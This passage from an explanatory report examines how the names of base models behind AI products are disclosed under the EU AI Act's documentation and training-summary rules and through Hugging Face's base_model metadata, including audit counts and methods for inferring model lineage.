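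The criterion is almost the opposite of what would help a buyer who wants to know whose model a product is built on. The less a company has changed its base model, the more misleading it is to call the result "our model", but the less likely the company is to count as a provider. Cursor is probably one of the few companies that meet the criterion, even though it has one of the better claims to have made something new.

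### Changes in 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists its main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on apps that make intimate images of people without their consent, and relief for medium-sized companies. None of the listed changes concerns companies that modify general-purpose models.

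Mayer Brown also gives two 2026 dates for the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. These are probably mistakes rather than signs of a new edition, because the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025 and contains the 10²³ threshold that Mayer Brown describes.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has since answered further questions from companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that one section covers modified and fine-tuned models, and that responsibility may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system. This seems to elaborate on the existing approach, with more weight on who runs the product. CADE also reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when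 those fail.

The compute thresholds may still change. An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of them among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the Commission raised the 10²⁵ threshold, the fixed cutoff for modifiers of models with systemic risk would rise too, but the cutoff for a modifier who knows the original model's compute would stay at one third of that compute.

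## Who learns the base model's name under EU rules?

Under EU rules, the public can learn a base model's name from only one document, the summary of training content that every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish. If a provider made its model by modifying another company's model that was already on the EU market, it must name the original in its summary. But most companies that build on someone else's model don't count as model providers, so they have no summary to publish. The AI Act's other documents go to authorities or business customers, and the notices that ordinary users see don't identify the model.

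### Documents for authorities and business customers

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a model's provider to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the contents, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence, training process, data sources and training compute. The list does not include the name of a base model. A company that modifies someone else's model only has to document the modification, but Larkspur could hardly describe its changes without naming Boreal. The authorities must keep the documentation confidential, and Lark's customers would never see it.

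The provider must also inform companies that want to build the model into their own products. Annex XII lists what it must tell them. This list is shorter and also has no entry for a base model. The companies might still identify the base model from other items on the list. A copy of the Llama licence reveals a Llama base, and a count of 1.04 trillion parameters could point to Kimi K2.5, since few other models have the same number. But the provider may protect its trade secrets when supplying this information, and an office worker who only uses the finished product has no right to it.

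The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, goes further. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show how they meet their duties under the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form with a row called "Model dependencies", where a provider lists any general-purpose models that it modified or fine-tuned to make its own. This row is meant for downstream companies as well as authorities. If Larkspur were a provider and had signed the chapter, a company that built on Lark's model should receive Boreal's name. Not every developer has signed the transparency chapter. xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on security (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

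The Code encourages companies to consider publishing parts of the form, and some do. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) lists this security model as a fine-tune of the company's own MAI-Code-1-Flash in a row titled "Model dependencies". The card is public, although Microsoft offers the model only to selected customers.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the Annex XI and Annex XII documents unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission allows this exemption for a licence that requires credit, but not for one that restricts use above a certain number of users, so a derivative under the Llama licence probably doesn't qualify.

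### High-risk systems and chatbots

Annex IV separately lists the technical documentation required from companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as software for sorting job applications. They must describe how they developed the system, including how they used, integrated or modified any "pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties". Unlike Article 53, Annex IV covers wrappers. If Larkspur sold Lark for screening job applicants, its documentation would have to cover Boreal even if Larkspur had trained nothing itself.

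The readers are national authorities and, for some products, certification bodies. An employer who buys the system receives instructions for use, which must cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks but don't have to name the base model. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

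Ordinary users are more likely to notice Article 50 than any other part of the Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has required chatbots to identify themselves as automated systems, deepfakes to carry a label, and AI-generated content to carry marks that software can detect. It does not require Lark to tell users which model it runs on. "You are chatting with Lark, an AI assistant" would satisfy the chatbot rule even if Boreal wrote every answer.

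| Document | Who must prepare it | Who can read it | Must it name the base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Model provider | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Not expressly |
| Integration information (Annex XII) | Model provider | Companies that build on the model | Not expressly |
| Model Documentation Form | Providers that sign the Code's transparency chapter | Authorities and companies that build on the model | Yes, if it was already on the market |
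| Public summary | Model provider, including open-source providers | Everyone | Yes, if it was already on the EU market |
| High-risk system documentation (Annex IV) | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities and certification bodies | It must describe third-party pre-trained systems |
| Article 50 notices | Companies that supply or use certain AI systems | Users and audiences | No |

### "Model dependencies" in the public summary

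Providers must write the public summary using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Section 1.2 of the template has a "Model dependencies" field, much like the row in the Code's form. A provider that made its model by modifying one or more general-purpose models "already placed on the Union market" must give each model's name and version and link to its summary, if one exists. Fine-tuning counts as modification, and "one or more" covers models made by merging others.

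The version makes the entry more useful than a "Built with Llama" badge. The Commission's own example of a versioned name is "Llama 3.1-405B".

The Commission designed the summary mainly for copyright holders. Suppose Larkspur trains Boreal further with 40 percent of the compute that Northlight used, which is enough to make Larkspur a provider. Larkspur's summary only has to cover the data it added. A novelist who wants to know whether her books helped to train Lark will also need Northlight's summary, which she can find through the "Model dependencies" field. The Commission also mentions competition among its aims, but the summary includes the base model's name largely because it would otherwise be incomplete.

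Larkspur must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should appear on the company's official website, "in a clearly visible and accessible manner", and alongside the model on all its public distribution channels. A download page clearly counts as such a channel. The model menu inside an app arguably does too, but Larkspur could probably link to the summary there and leave Boreal's name out of the interface.

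Northlight can waive its licence's attribution terms in a private contract, but it can't release Larkspur from this duty under EU law. The duty has no revenue threshold, and it applies even if Larkspur never publishes the weights. Composer 2 probably made Cursor a provider. If so, Cursor had to publish a summary naming Kimi K2.5 when it released Composer 2 in the EU, whatever Moonshot and Fireworks had agreed.

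The notice is less clear about longer chains of modified models. If a hobbyist lightly fine-tunes Boreal and Larkspur then trains the hobbyist's version heavily, Larkspur could enter only the hobbyist's model in the field. Readers could normally follow the link to that model's summary to find the model it was built from, but the hobbyist is below the provider threshold and has no summary. Larkspur might instead have to name Boreal, on the view that a light fine-tune is legally still the same model, but the template doesn't settle this.

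### Models that produced the training data

Section 2.5 of the template covers distillation. If Larkspur trains its model directly on another AI model's outputs, it must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated them and link to that model's summary where one exists. The section also covers AI feedback in reinforcement learning, so it can apply to a model that only graded answers during training. If the other model isn't on the market, Larkspur must provide information about it, including a general description of its training data if Larkspur knows this and copyright holders may need it.

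A student model trained from scratch has no base model to list under "Model dependencies", so its teacher's name would appear only in Section 2.5. If the student started from Qwen and learned from Boreal's answers, Larkspur would have to name Qwen under "Model dependencies" and Boreal in Section 2.5. If the teacher were Llama, its licence would require Larkspur to name only the teacher. But the EU duty applies only if Larkspur is the student's provider, and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen models probably received far too little extra training to make DeepSeek their provider.

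The Commission gives competition as one reason for these questions. It expects that if the public knows which models helped to train other models, users and companies will better understand how others have used their models and will avoid becoming locked in to one supplier.

A company can still train on another model's outputs without naming that model, because Section 2.5 covers only synthetic data that the provider created or commissioned. If a third party publishes a large set of Boreal's answers as a free dataset and Larkspur trains on it, Larkspur reports it in Section 2.1 with other public datasets. Larkspur must name and link to the dataset only if it makes up more than 3 percent of Larkspur's public training data of that type, such as text. A reader would then have to open the dataset's page to learn that Boreal generated the answers, if the publisher mentioned it.

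Section 2.5 also excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, for example by writing descriptions of images. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) shows that the line between these uses and generating synthetic data can be unclear. In the field for models that generated synthetic data, Microsoft wrote that it had used "a variety of publicly available general-purpose AI models", with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 as examples. It said the models were used for labelling, quality checks, removing duplicates and describing code, most of which the template excludes. Microsoft may have disclosed more than it had to, but it put "e.g." before the two names, so readers can't tell which other models it used.

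### Who doesn't have to name a base model

Companies below the provider threshold are the largest group outside these rules. An ordinary fine-tune uses far less compute than the one-third threshold. Larkspur could fine-tune Boreal on its office correspondence and call the result its own model without having to give anyone a summary. It could publish one voluntarily, but a company that wants to look independent has no reason to.

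Wrapper companies don't have to publish a summary either, because they provide a product rather than a model. Northlight would publish a summary for Boreal, but wouldn't have to list the products that run on Boreal. A reader can follow the summaries from a model back to its ancestors, but has no similar way to trace a product like Lark to the model inside it.

A provider also doesn't have to name a base that was never on the EU market. Most popular open-weight models, probably including Kimi K2.5, are on that market because Europeans can download them from public sites. The exception matters more for private arrangements. If Northlight sold Larkspur an unreleased version of Boreal, or a model offered only in the United States, Larkspur could leave the name out. But the Commission limits a summary to the modification only when the original model was already on the EU market, so Larkspur might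 have to describe more of the training data, and it might not know what that data was.

As a result, an entry of "N/A" doesn't prove that a company trained its model from scratch. It could also mean that the base model was never on the EU market, or that the company wrongly left it out.

Summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025 aren't due until August 2027. If the providers of these models can't recover some of the information despite their best efforts, they may explain the gap.

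### How many summaries exist

The most detailed public count comes from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. In the Lab's paper, Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five documents they had found by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. The documents covered Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss Apertus models, the Polish model Bielik, Bria's image generator and Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft hadn't described the Phi-4 document as a public summary under the AI Act, but the researchers included it because its structure resembled the template.

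Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for the training data summaries using search engines and AI search tools, then checked model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They began with the best-known developers, found none, and turned to the European Open Source AI Index to identify other models and providers. In March, their paper *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) still reported that the leading developers had published no summaries.

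The number of public summaries rose quickly around the start of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August, and the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 by 2 December.

| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Graded | Judged missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 5 | 5 | No count |
| 7 August | 39 | 38 | 20 |
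| 2 December | 80 | 64 | 46 |

These are the Lab's own counts, not official ones, and they don't give a compliance rate. The number of missing summaries more than doubled while many companies were publishing theirs, which suggests that the Lab was also checking more models. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries found, but some of those are for models such as Phi-2 that came out long before August 2025 and don't need a summary yet. The list of missing summaries, which the Lab calls preliminary, is incomplete. Neither it nor the list of summaries found includes any Qwen or Kimi models. Providers that build on Qwen or Kimi, two of the model families that other companies most visibly build on, may therefore have no summary to link to.

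A summary can also be hard to find. In August the Lab complained that it had come across some, such as Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's, almost by accident. It had to follow several links to reach OpenAI's, which was on a general help page about the AI Act. It also had trouble telling which models a summary covered. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lab couldn't tell whether Luna was the base for Sol. An ordinary buyer is unlikely to work out how models from several companies are related if specialists can't do it for two models from one company.

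The Lab gives each summary two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. It divides the document into eight parts and scores up to 242 details as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then averages the scores, giving more weight to important details, and converts the results to letters. For the first five documents, one researcher did the scoring and another checked it, so the grades don't come from two independent readings.

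A company can get a low grade without breaking the law, because the Lab also gives credit for optional information. A provider can also get a high grade without disclosing its base model. SmolLM3 received a B+ for transparency although, according to Blankvoort and colleagues, its summary gave no details of the earlier model it came from. They didn't deduct points because they assumed that the earlier model predated the duty and were unsure how the law applied. The template seems clearer. It requires the provider to name any general-purpose base model that was on the EU market, but to link to that model's summary only if it has one.

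### What providers write about their base models

Microsoft fills in the "Model dependencies" field for its recent models. Three of the four in the table come from its own earlier work, and it lists no base for MAI-Thinking-1.

| Model | Date of summary | "Model dependencies" entry |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 2 June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 (coming soon to the EU) |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | 27 July 2026 | MAI-Code-1-Flash, which is based on MAI-Thinking-1 |
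| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 11 August 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1, MAI-Code-1-Flash |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 12 August 2026 | N/A |

Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) named MAI-Thinking-1 even though the template didn't yet require it to, since MAI-Thinking-1 wasn't on the EU market. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) named it again on 11 August. The model entered the EU market the next day, according to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The entry for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash names both the model it was built on and that model's own base, so readers don't have to look up the intermediate model. However, the entry appears to lack the required link to the intermediate model's summary, which Microsoft had published in June.

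These disclosures are easy for Microsoft because it loses nothing by saying that one of its models came from another, and "in-house" is a selling point for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. A model derived from another company's model is a better test of disclosure.

Microsoft made MAI-DS-R1 by training DeepSeek-R1 further, mainly so that the model would answer questions on topics that the Chinese original avoided. Microsoft's model card on Hugging Face, *MAI-DS-R1*, names DeepSeek-R1 as the base in its first sentence. The version of the separate data summary that Microsoft (2025) uploaded in December has no "Model dependencies" field and doesn't mention DeepSeek anywhere. Microsoft answered "Yes" to the summary's question about synthetic data but didn't name the model that generated it. Microsoft explains on its Azure catalogue page, also called *MAI-DS-R1*, that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and answers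 for the training questions. On the Commission's template, DeepSeek-R1 would have belonged in both the model dependencies and synthetic data fields.

Two days later, Microsoft (2025) updated the summary for a compressed version of the model. The updated summary still had no field for the base model, but it mentioned the "original DeepSeek-R1" in a sentence about why Microsoft had chosen the data. Neither document seems to have a later version that adds the field. Microsoft's summaries from June 2026 onwards include it, so the omission may reflect an older in-house format rather than a decision to hide DeepSeek's name. Microsoft also disclosed the name in the model card, where its *Update README.md* put the link to the summary directly below the line that names DeepSeek-R1.

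The omission probably isn't a breach of the AI Act. Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April 2025, so any summary isn't due until August 2027, and Microsoft may never have to publish one. DeepSeek pretrained the model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, while Microsoft used about 460,000 examples. A single pass over those examples would use a third as much compute only if they averaged more than 10 million tokens each. Still, someone who read only the summary would have learned what data Microsoft added but not that the model came from DeepSeek.

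SpeakLeash, the open collaboration behind Bielik, is the clearest example of a developer naming someone else's model. Blankvoort and colleagues report that its summary describes Bielik v3 11B Instruct as a fine-tuned version of Mistral. SpeakLeash published the summary on its website and linked to it from the model card, so people who download the model can easily find it.

PLLuM, a family of models from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, is harder to classify. AI Accountability Lab's *PLLuM 2512 Base* lists the 12-billion-parameter base model as a "New model" rather than a fine-tuned one. Its developers may still have started from another model's weights. They built an earlier PLLuM model of the same size on Mistral NeMo, and a researcher could reasonably call a heavily retrained model new.

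Cursor is on none of the Lab's three lists: summaries graded, summaries awaiting a grade and summaries considered missing. It may still have published one, since the Lab had trouble finding others. Its absence also means that the Lab hasn't publicly judged whether Cursor owes a summary. If Cursor is a provider and has no summary for Composer 2, it has failed to make the only EU disclosure that would have publicly named Kimi at the launch.

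### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. A provider that publishes no summary, or an incomplete one, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $2 billion, the figure press reports gave for Cursor, 3 percent would be about $60 million.

The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives it as 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office. It required them to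 supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. A company can be fined for a misleading reply, and if the reply isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. As of early December, there appears to be no public record of a fine over a summary. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expected more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

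These requests went to companies with no summary, which is easier to establish than a false entry. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking training data work by work. A base model's name should be easier to verify, since the office can demand the technical documentation and compare the two. However, it may not have the staff to do this routinely. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of the pace and resources of enforcement.

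Outsiders have few formal ways to prompt such a check. Under Article 89, a company that builds its product on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission about that model's provider. Insiders can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. But the AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security. So an insurer that builds its own software on Lark's model could formally complain that Larkspur's summary leaves out Boreal, but an ordinary subscriber to Lark or a rival of Larkspur could not.

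## How does Hugging Face record base models, and how reliable are the records?

Anyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can name its parent in a metadata field called base_model, and Hugging Face uses the entries to build public family trees. The field covers the ordinary fine-tunes that EU rules leave out, but filling it in is optional. About 30 percent of the models on the site name a parent. It isn't known how many of the others have a parent, and Hugging Face doesn't appear to check whether the named parent is correct.

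### Model cards

A model card is a document that describes a model's origin, uses and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), a paper from a research project at Google. They focused mainly on how well a model works, for whom and for what purposes, rather than on which earlier model it came from.

On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file called README.md that is stored with the model's weights and displayed as the model's main page. *Building a model card*, Hugging Face's lesson for developers, describes the card as arguably as important as the model files, but says that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". The lesson recommends seven sections, including intended uses and evaluation results, but none specifically for a base model. A developer who follows it would probably mention the base model under "model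 description" or "training procedure", if at all.

Estimates of how many models have a model card vary. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards and found that 44.2 percent of models had one. Laufer and colleagues counted 1,247,149 cards among 1.86 million models in 2025, or 67 percent. But Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) reported in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that more than half of about 1.5 million models had no card, and elsewhere in the paper that over 60 percent had none.

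The gap probably exists because the two groups counted differently. Laufer and colleagues, for instance, included cards as short as 11 characters, which a stricter count might treat as missing. The site's growth doesn't explain the gap. If about 750,000 models had cards at the time of the Atlas paper, and all of the next 360,000 arrived with one, the total would be only 1.1 million.

They also found that nearly every model with a declared parent or child has a model card. This is almost true by definition for the children, because the base_model field that names the parent is part of the card file.

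### The base_model field

The top of a card file can contain a block of metadata, written as labelled lines that software can read. If Larkspur fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Boreal and published the weights, the block might include:

```yaml
license: other
base_model: northlight/boreal-7b
base_model_relation: finetune
```

The second line gives the parent's Hugging Face identifier, an account name and a model name, which usually identifies one particular release. The third line gives the relation between the two models, which can be finetune, adapter, merge or quantized. If the uploader leaves this line out, Hugging Face infers the relation.

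A merge has several parents, so the uploader lists them:

```yaml
base_model:
- user-one/boreal-email
- user-two/boreal-spreadsheets
base_model_relation: merge
```

Hugging Face shows the base model on the derivative's page, and users can search for all the models that name a given base. The company calls the linked models a model tree. A Northlight engineer who discovers a flaw in Boreal could use the tree to find the declared derivatives and warn their makers.

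None of the four relations describes distillation, so Larkspur would have to mention a teacher model in the text of the model card, where a search by base model would not find it.

The field lists only a model's immediate parents, so finding the original base can take several steps. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports that 42.8 percent of the base models in its dataset were themselves fine-tuned from other models. Some of the model families Laufer and colleagues mapped were nearly 40 generations deep.

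One missing entry near the top of a tree can therefore hide the origin of many models below it. Suppose an early fine-tune of Boreal becomes popular, but its maker leaves the field blank. If 500 developers build on that fine-tune and correctly name it as their base, all 500 models will still seem unrelated to Boreal. The risk is considerable because models are concentrated in a few large families. In the same 2025 dataset, 161 original models accounted for 98,436 of the 109,211 models in fine-tuning chains, or 90.1 percent.

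### Who fills in the field, and who checks it

Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises developers to include base_model "if applicable", meaning if the model is a fine-tuned, quantized or merged version of another. They can enter it in a form on the website or edit the card file.

Developers often don't have to record the base model themselves, because many training libraries add metadata automatically when a model is uploaded. Hugging Face's Transformers and PEFT libraries can both fill in the base model. The configuration file for PEFT, which is used to train adapters, also has an entry for the base model's name or location. Popular merging tools typically list the parent models in the model card they generate, according to Horwitz and colleagues.

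Laufer and colleagues found wording such as "automatically generated" in about 30 percent of derivatives' cards. It appeared only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, so they think it comes from the libraries developers use to make these models. They also found that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. Developers of derivatives evidently write less, so automatic entries matter more.

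Automatic entries make disclosure the default for developers who use these tools, because the software records which model it loaded. But if a developer loaded the base from a folder on their own computer, the tool may record the folder's name, which means nothing to anyone else. A developer who wants to hide the base can also delete the line before publishing the card.

Hugging Face's documentation for the field doesn't mention any check that entries are true. An uploader could name the wrong version by mistake, or name a famous model it never used, perhaps to attract people searching for that model's derivatives. Hugging Face could test many of these claims because it often stores the weights of both the uploaded model and the named base model.

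### How many models name a parent

In an audit of permissive licences, Jewitt and colleagues found that 568,496 of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face (29.6 percent) had a base_model tag on 8 August 2025. Horwitz and colleagues had found a few months earlier that fewer than 30 percent of models named a parent.

This does not mean that 70 percent of developers failed to disclose a base model. Both studies counted every model on the site, including models that have no parent, such as Boreal itself. The site also holds many reinforcement-learning models, which are often small programs that students train from scratch. If d is the share of all models that are derivatives, and r is the share of derivatives that name a parent, then

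d × r ≈ 0.296.

If half of all models were derivatives, about 59 percent of those derivatives would have named a parent, compared with 37 percent if 80 percent of models were derivatives. No study seems to have reliably measured the share of models that are derivatives, which would require tracing the origins of a random sample without relying on the models' metadata.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half had no entry for how they were derived. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered the 97,940 models, out of 2.9 million, with more than 100 downloads. It used a tool that turns a model's page into an inventory of its components. By the tool's measure, the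 models' cards were 19.51 percent complete on average. The score covers matters such as training datasets, limitations and environmental impact, so it indicates thin documentation in general rather than a missing base model.

| Study | Models counted | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | About 1.5 million | Name a parent | Under 30% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 1,922,385 | Have a base_model tag | 29.6% |
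| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | Have a model card | 67.0% |
| Ajibode and colleagues | 317,133 language models | Lack an entry for the method of derivation | Over 50% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | Average completeness of the card | 19.5% |

*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 1.82 million models, which found that 96 percent had at least one important metadata field missing or wrong. A model that lacked only a licence would count towards this total, so the figure doesn't show how often the base model is missing from the metadata.

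### Broken and mistaken links

Even when an entry is correct, its link breaks if the owner deletes the base model. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models that others had named as a source, and 1,612 of them, almost 5 percent, were no longer on the site. The most widely used of the missing models was the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its publisher, Runway, had removed it, which broke 3,038 references. The page for a derived model still names the missing base model, but readers can't follow the link to find that model's card, its licence or the model it was built on.

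Wrong entries are harder to count. A parent should normally be uploaded before its child, and Horwitz and colleagues found that this was true for 99.73 percent of more than 400,000 declared pairs. Some of the remaining pairs, roughly 1,100, may be false claims, but others probably have innocent explanations, such as a developer uploading the parent late or deleting it and uploading it again.

The test also misses most possible errors. If Larkspur named an older model unrelated to Lark, the dates would look normal. No large study seems to have compared declared parents with the models' weights to find out how many declarations are true.

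### Filling in a missing parent

On Hugging Face, people other than a model's owner can propose corrections to its card through a pull request, a suggested edit that the owner can accept or reject. The company's automated Librarian Bot has suggested base_model entries this way after finding the base's name in the text of a card. This helps when an owner wrote "a fine-tuned version of Boreal" in the description but forgot the metadata. It doesn't help when the owner never mentioned Boreal, and an owner who doesn't want the entry can ignore the request.

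On Hugging Face, anyone can submit an evaluation result for someone else's model, and the result appears on the model's page with a "community" badge. The company's guidance mentions no equivalent for base models. A similar badge would let outsiders publicly propose a base model that the owner hadn't named, although Hugging Face would have to deal with false or malicious claims.

Researchers who study model family trees can fill gaps in their own data without the model owner's consent. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) uses the base_model tags first and, if a model has none, checks other places, including the card's data and the base-model entry in an adapter's configuration file. Someone who checks only the tag will therefore miss some parent models that developers disclosed elsewhere.

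The ordinary text of a model card can also identify the base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tests this with 2,055 models, 94 percent of them fine-tunes, whose base models were known. The benchmark's makers had removed the metadata blocks from the cards. A simple program listed every model identifier in the remaining text, in order of appearance. The list included the correct base model for 54.3 percent of the models, almost always in first place. Overall, the program did about as well as a machine-learning method that predicted the base model from the network of links between models.

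So developers who disclose a base in the metadata often name it in the text too. For the other 45.7 percent of models in the test, identifiers in the text would not have revealed the base. Developers who leave the metadata field blank may well omit the base from the text too, so the test doesn't show that the text would reveal the base for half of those models.

Configuration files, which software needs to set up a model before loading its weights, can also contain clues about the base model. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce one from a chatbot called rockchatbot. It includes the line "_name_or_path": "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", which apparently names the model its developer started from. However, the entry can also be an uninformative folder name, and anyone can edit it.

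Ajibode and colleagues used configuration files to work out how a developer had made a model. In the files they compared, developers who adapted a model had often removed general text-generation settings, such as "temperature", which controls randomness, and added settings for a specific task or for quantization. The researchers trained classifiers on the names of the settings and the models' tags, then used the classifiers to fill in missing licences and methods of derivation for 167,089 models.

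The classifiers' predictions raised the number of chains with traceable methods from 31,795 to 131,788. Fine-tuning had been heavily under-reported and became the most common pattern, at 56.62 percent. But the classifiers predict the method, such as fine-tuning or merging, not the parent's name, so they could indicate that Lark is a fine-tune without identifying Boreal as its parent.

### Inferring links from the weights

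Horwitz and colleagues tried to recover the parents themselves. They wanted to build a "Model Atlas", a map of all public models in which arrows lead from parents to children. To fill in missing arrows, they compared models' weights using

Dᵢⱼ = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the lists of weights in models i and j. The formula subtracts each weight in one model from the matching weight in the other, squares the differences and adds them up. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so relatives have a small distance. To save computing time, the researchers could reduce each model to about 100 of its neurons with almost no loss of accuracy.

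A small distance shows that two models are related, but not which came first. Two siblings can also be closer to each other than to their parent. Horwitz and colleagues therefore added several rules based on how developers use the site:

- They considered only earlier uploads as possible parents, because declared parents are nearly always older than their children.
- They assumed that quantized models and exact copies have no children. Among the models with documented relations, this was true of 99.41 percent of quantized ones.
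- They distinguished two patterns, which they call snakes and fans. In a snake, a developer saves a series of versions during one training run, so each version's parent is the one before. In a fan, a developer makes many versions of one model with different settings, so they all have the same parent. If models with similar weights also had similar upload times, the researchers assumed a snake and chose the nearest earlier model. Otherwise they assumed a fan and chose the oldest of the close relatives.
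- For merges, they used the parents listed in the card when these were available.

In a test that treated the declared links as correct, the method found the right parent for 78.87 percent of models in a Qwen family, 80.44 percent in a Llama family and 85.10 percent in a Stable Diffusion family. The best alternative method reached 32.81, 25.00 and 50.51 percent.

Roughly one link in five or six was wrong, so these results are good enough for studying broad trends but not for accusing a particular company. A wrong link need not point to the wrong family. The method could mistake one of Boreal's children for another and still correctly place Lark among Boreal's descendants. The test used models whose makers had openly named a parent, so it would not include models whose developers had altered the weights to hide the base. Because the method compares weights, it also can't detect distillation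 or examine a private model.

### What a blank field means

A blank base_model field can mean that a company trained its model from scratch, forgot to name the base or chose to hide it. Hugging Face's guidance has no entry for "trained from scratch", so a visitor can't tell these cases apart from the field alone.

Much of the missing information is probably missing by accident. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports what 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in applications said about documentation. Publishers' reasons for leaving it incomplete included time pressure and technical complexity. A hobbyist who uploads several experiments at once may not bother to fill in the model card for each.

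The survey also suggests that users put limited pressure on publishers to disclose base models. Only 25.0 percent of users rated disclosure of the base model as critical when choosing a model, compared with 48.8 percent of publishers. More users gave that rating to a model's size, documentation, licence and benchmark results. Just under a third of each group traced a model's ancestry beyond the immediate parent. About 5 percent of invited users and 7 percent of invited publishers took part. People who care about documentation may have been more likely to answer, so interest in base models could be even lower among developers generally.

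Hugging Face describes no penalty for leaving the base model field blank. It can take down a model, but a missing entry doesn't break a rule if the field is optional. A licence may still require the uploader to credit the base model. The field gives uploaders an easy, standard place to do so, but they can leave it blank.

Hugging Face could make the base model field compulsory and add "none" as an answer. But Horwitz and colleagues think forcing developers to document their models is "doomed to fail". They compare it to documenting computer code, which everyone recommends and few people do. They also point out that a new requirement would not help with the millions of models already online.

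The second objection is right, but the comparison with code documentation seems weaker for the base-model field. Good documentation for a program can take days to write, while naming a base model takes one line, which the training software can often fill in. Requiring an answer wouldn't stop a company from lying, but a company hiding its base model would have to publish a false statement instead of leaving the field blank. Journalists, customers and regulators can act more easily on a false statement than on a blank.

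### Products without a model page

The base_model field is part of a model's page on Hugging Face, so a company that never publishes a model there has nowhere to fill it in. If Larkspur sells Lark only through an app or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model), Lark does not appear in Boreal's model tree, whether Lark is a wrapper or a heavily retrained model on Larkspur's own servers. Cursor offered Composer 2 this way, so a developer had to inspect its network traffic to discover the link to Kimi.

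Apps that run on Hugging Face itself are a small exception. Developers can host demonstrations, called Spaces, on the site. If a demonstration downloads its model from Hugging Face, the site links the two, so visitors can see which model it uses. Commercial assistants like Lark generally run elsewhere.

A model tree therefore understates how widely companies use a base model, and the missing uses are often commercial. Boreal's tree, for example, omits an office assistant with a million subscribers, though it may list a hobbyist's fine-tune with twelve downloads.

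### Independent indexes

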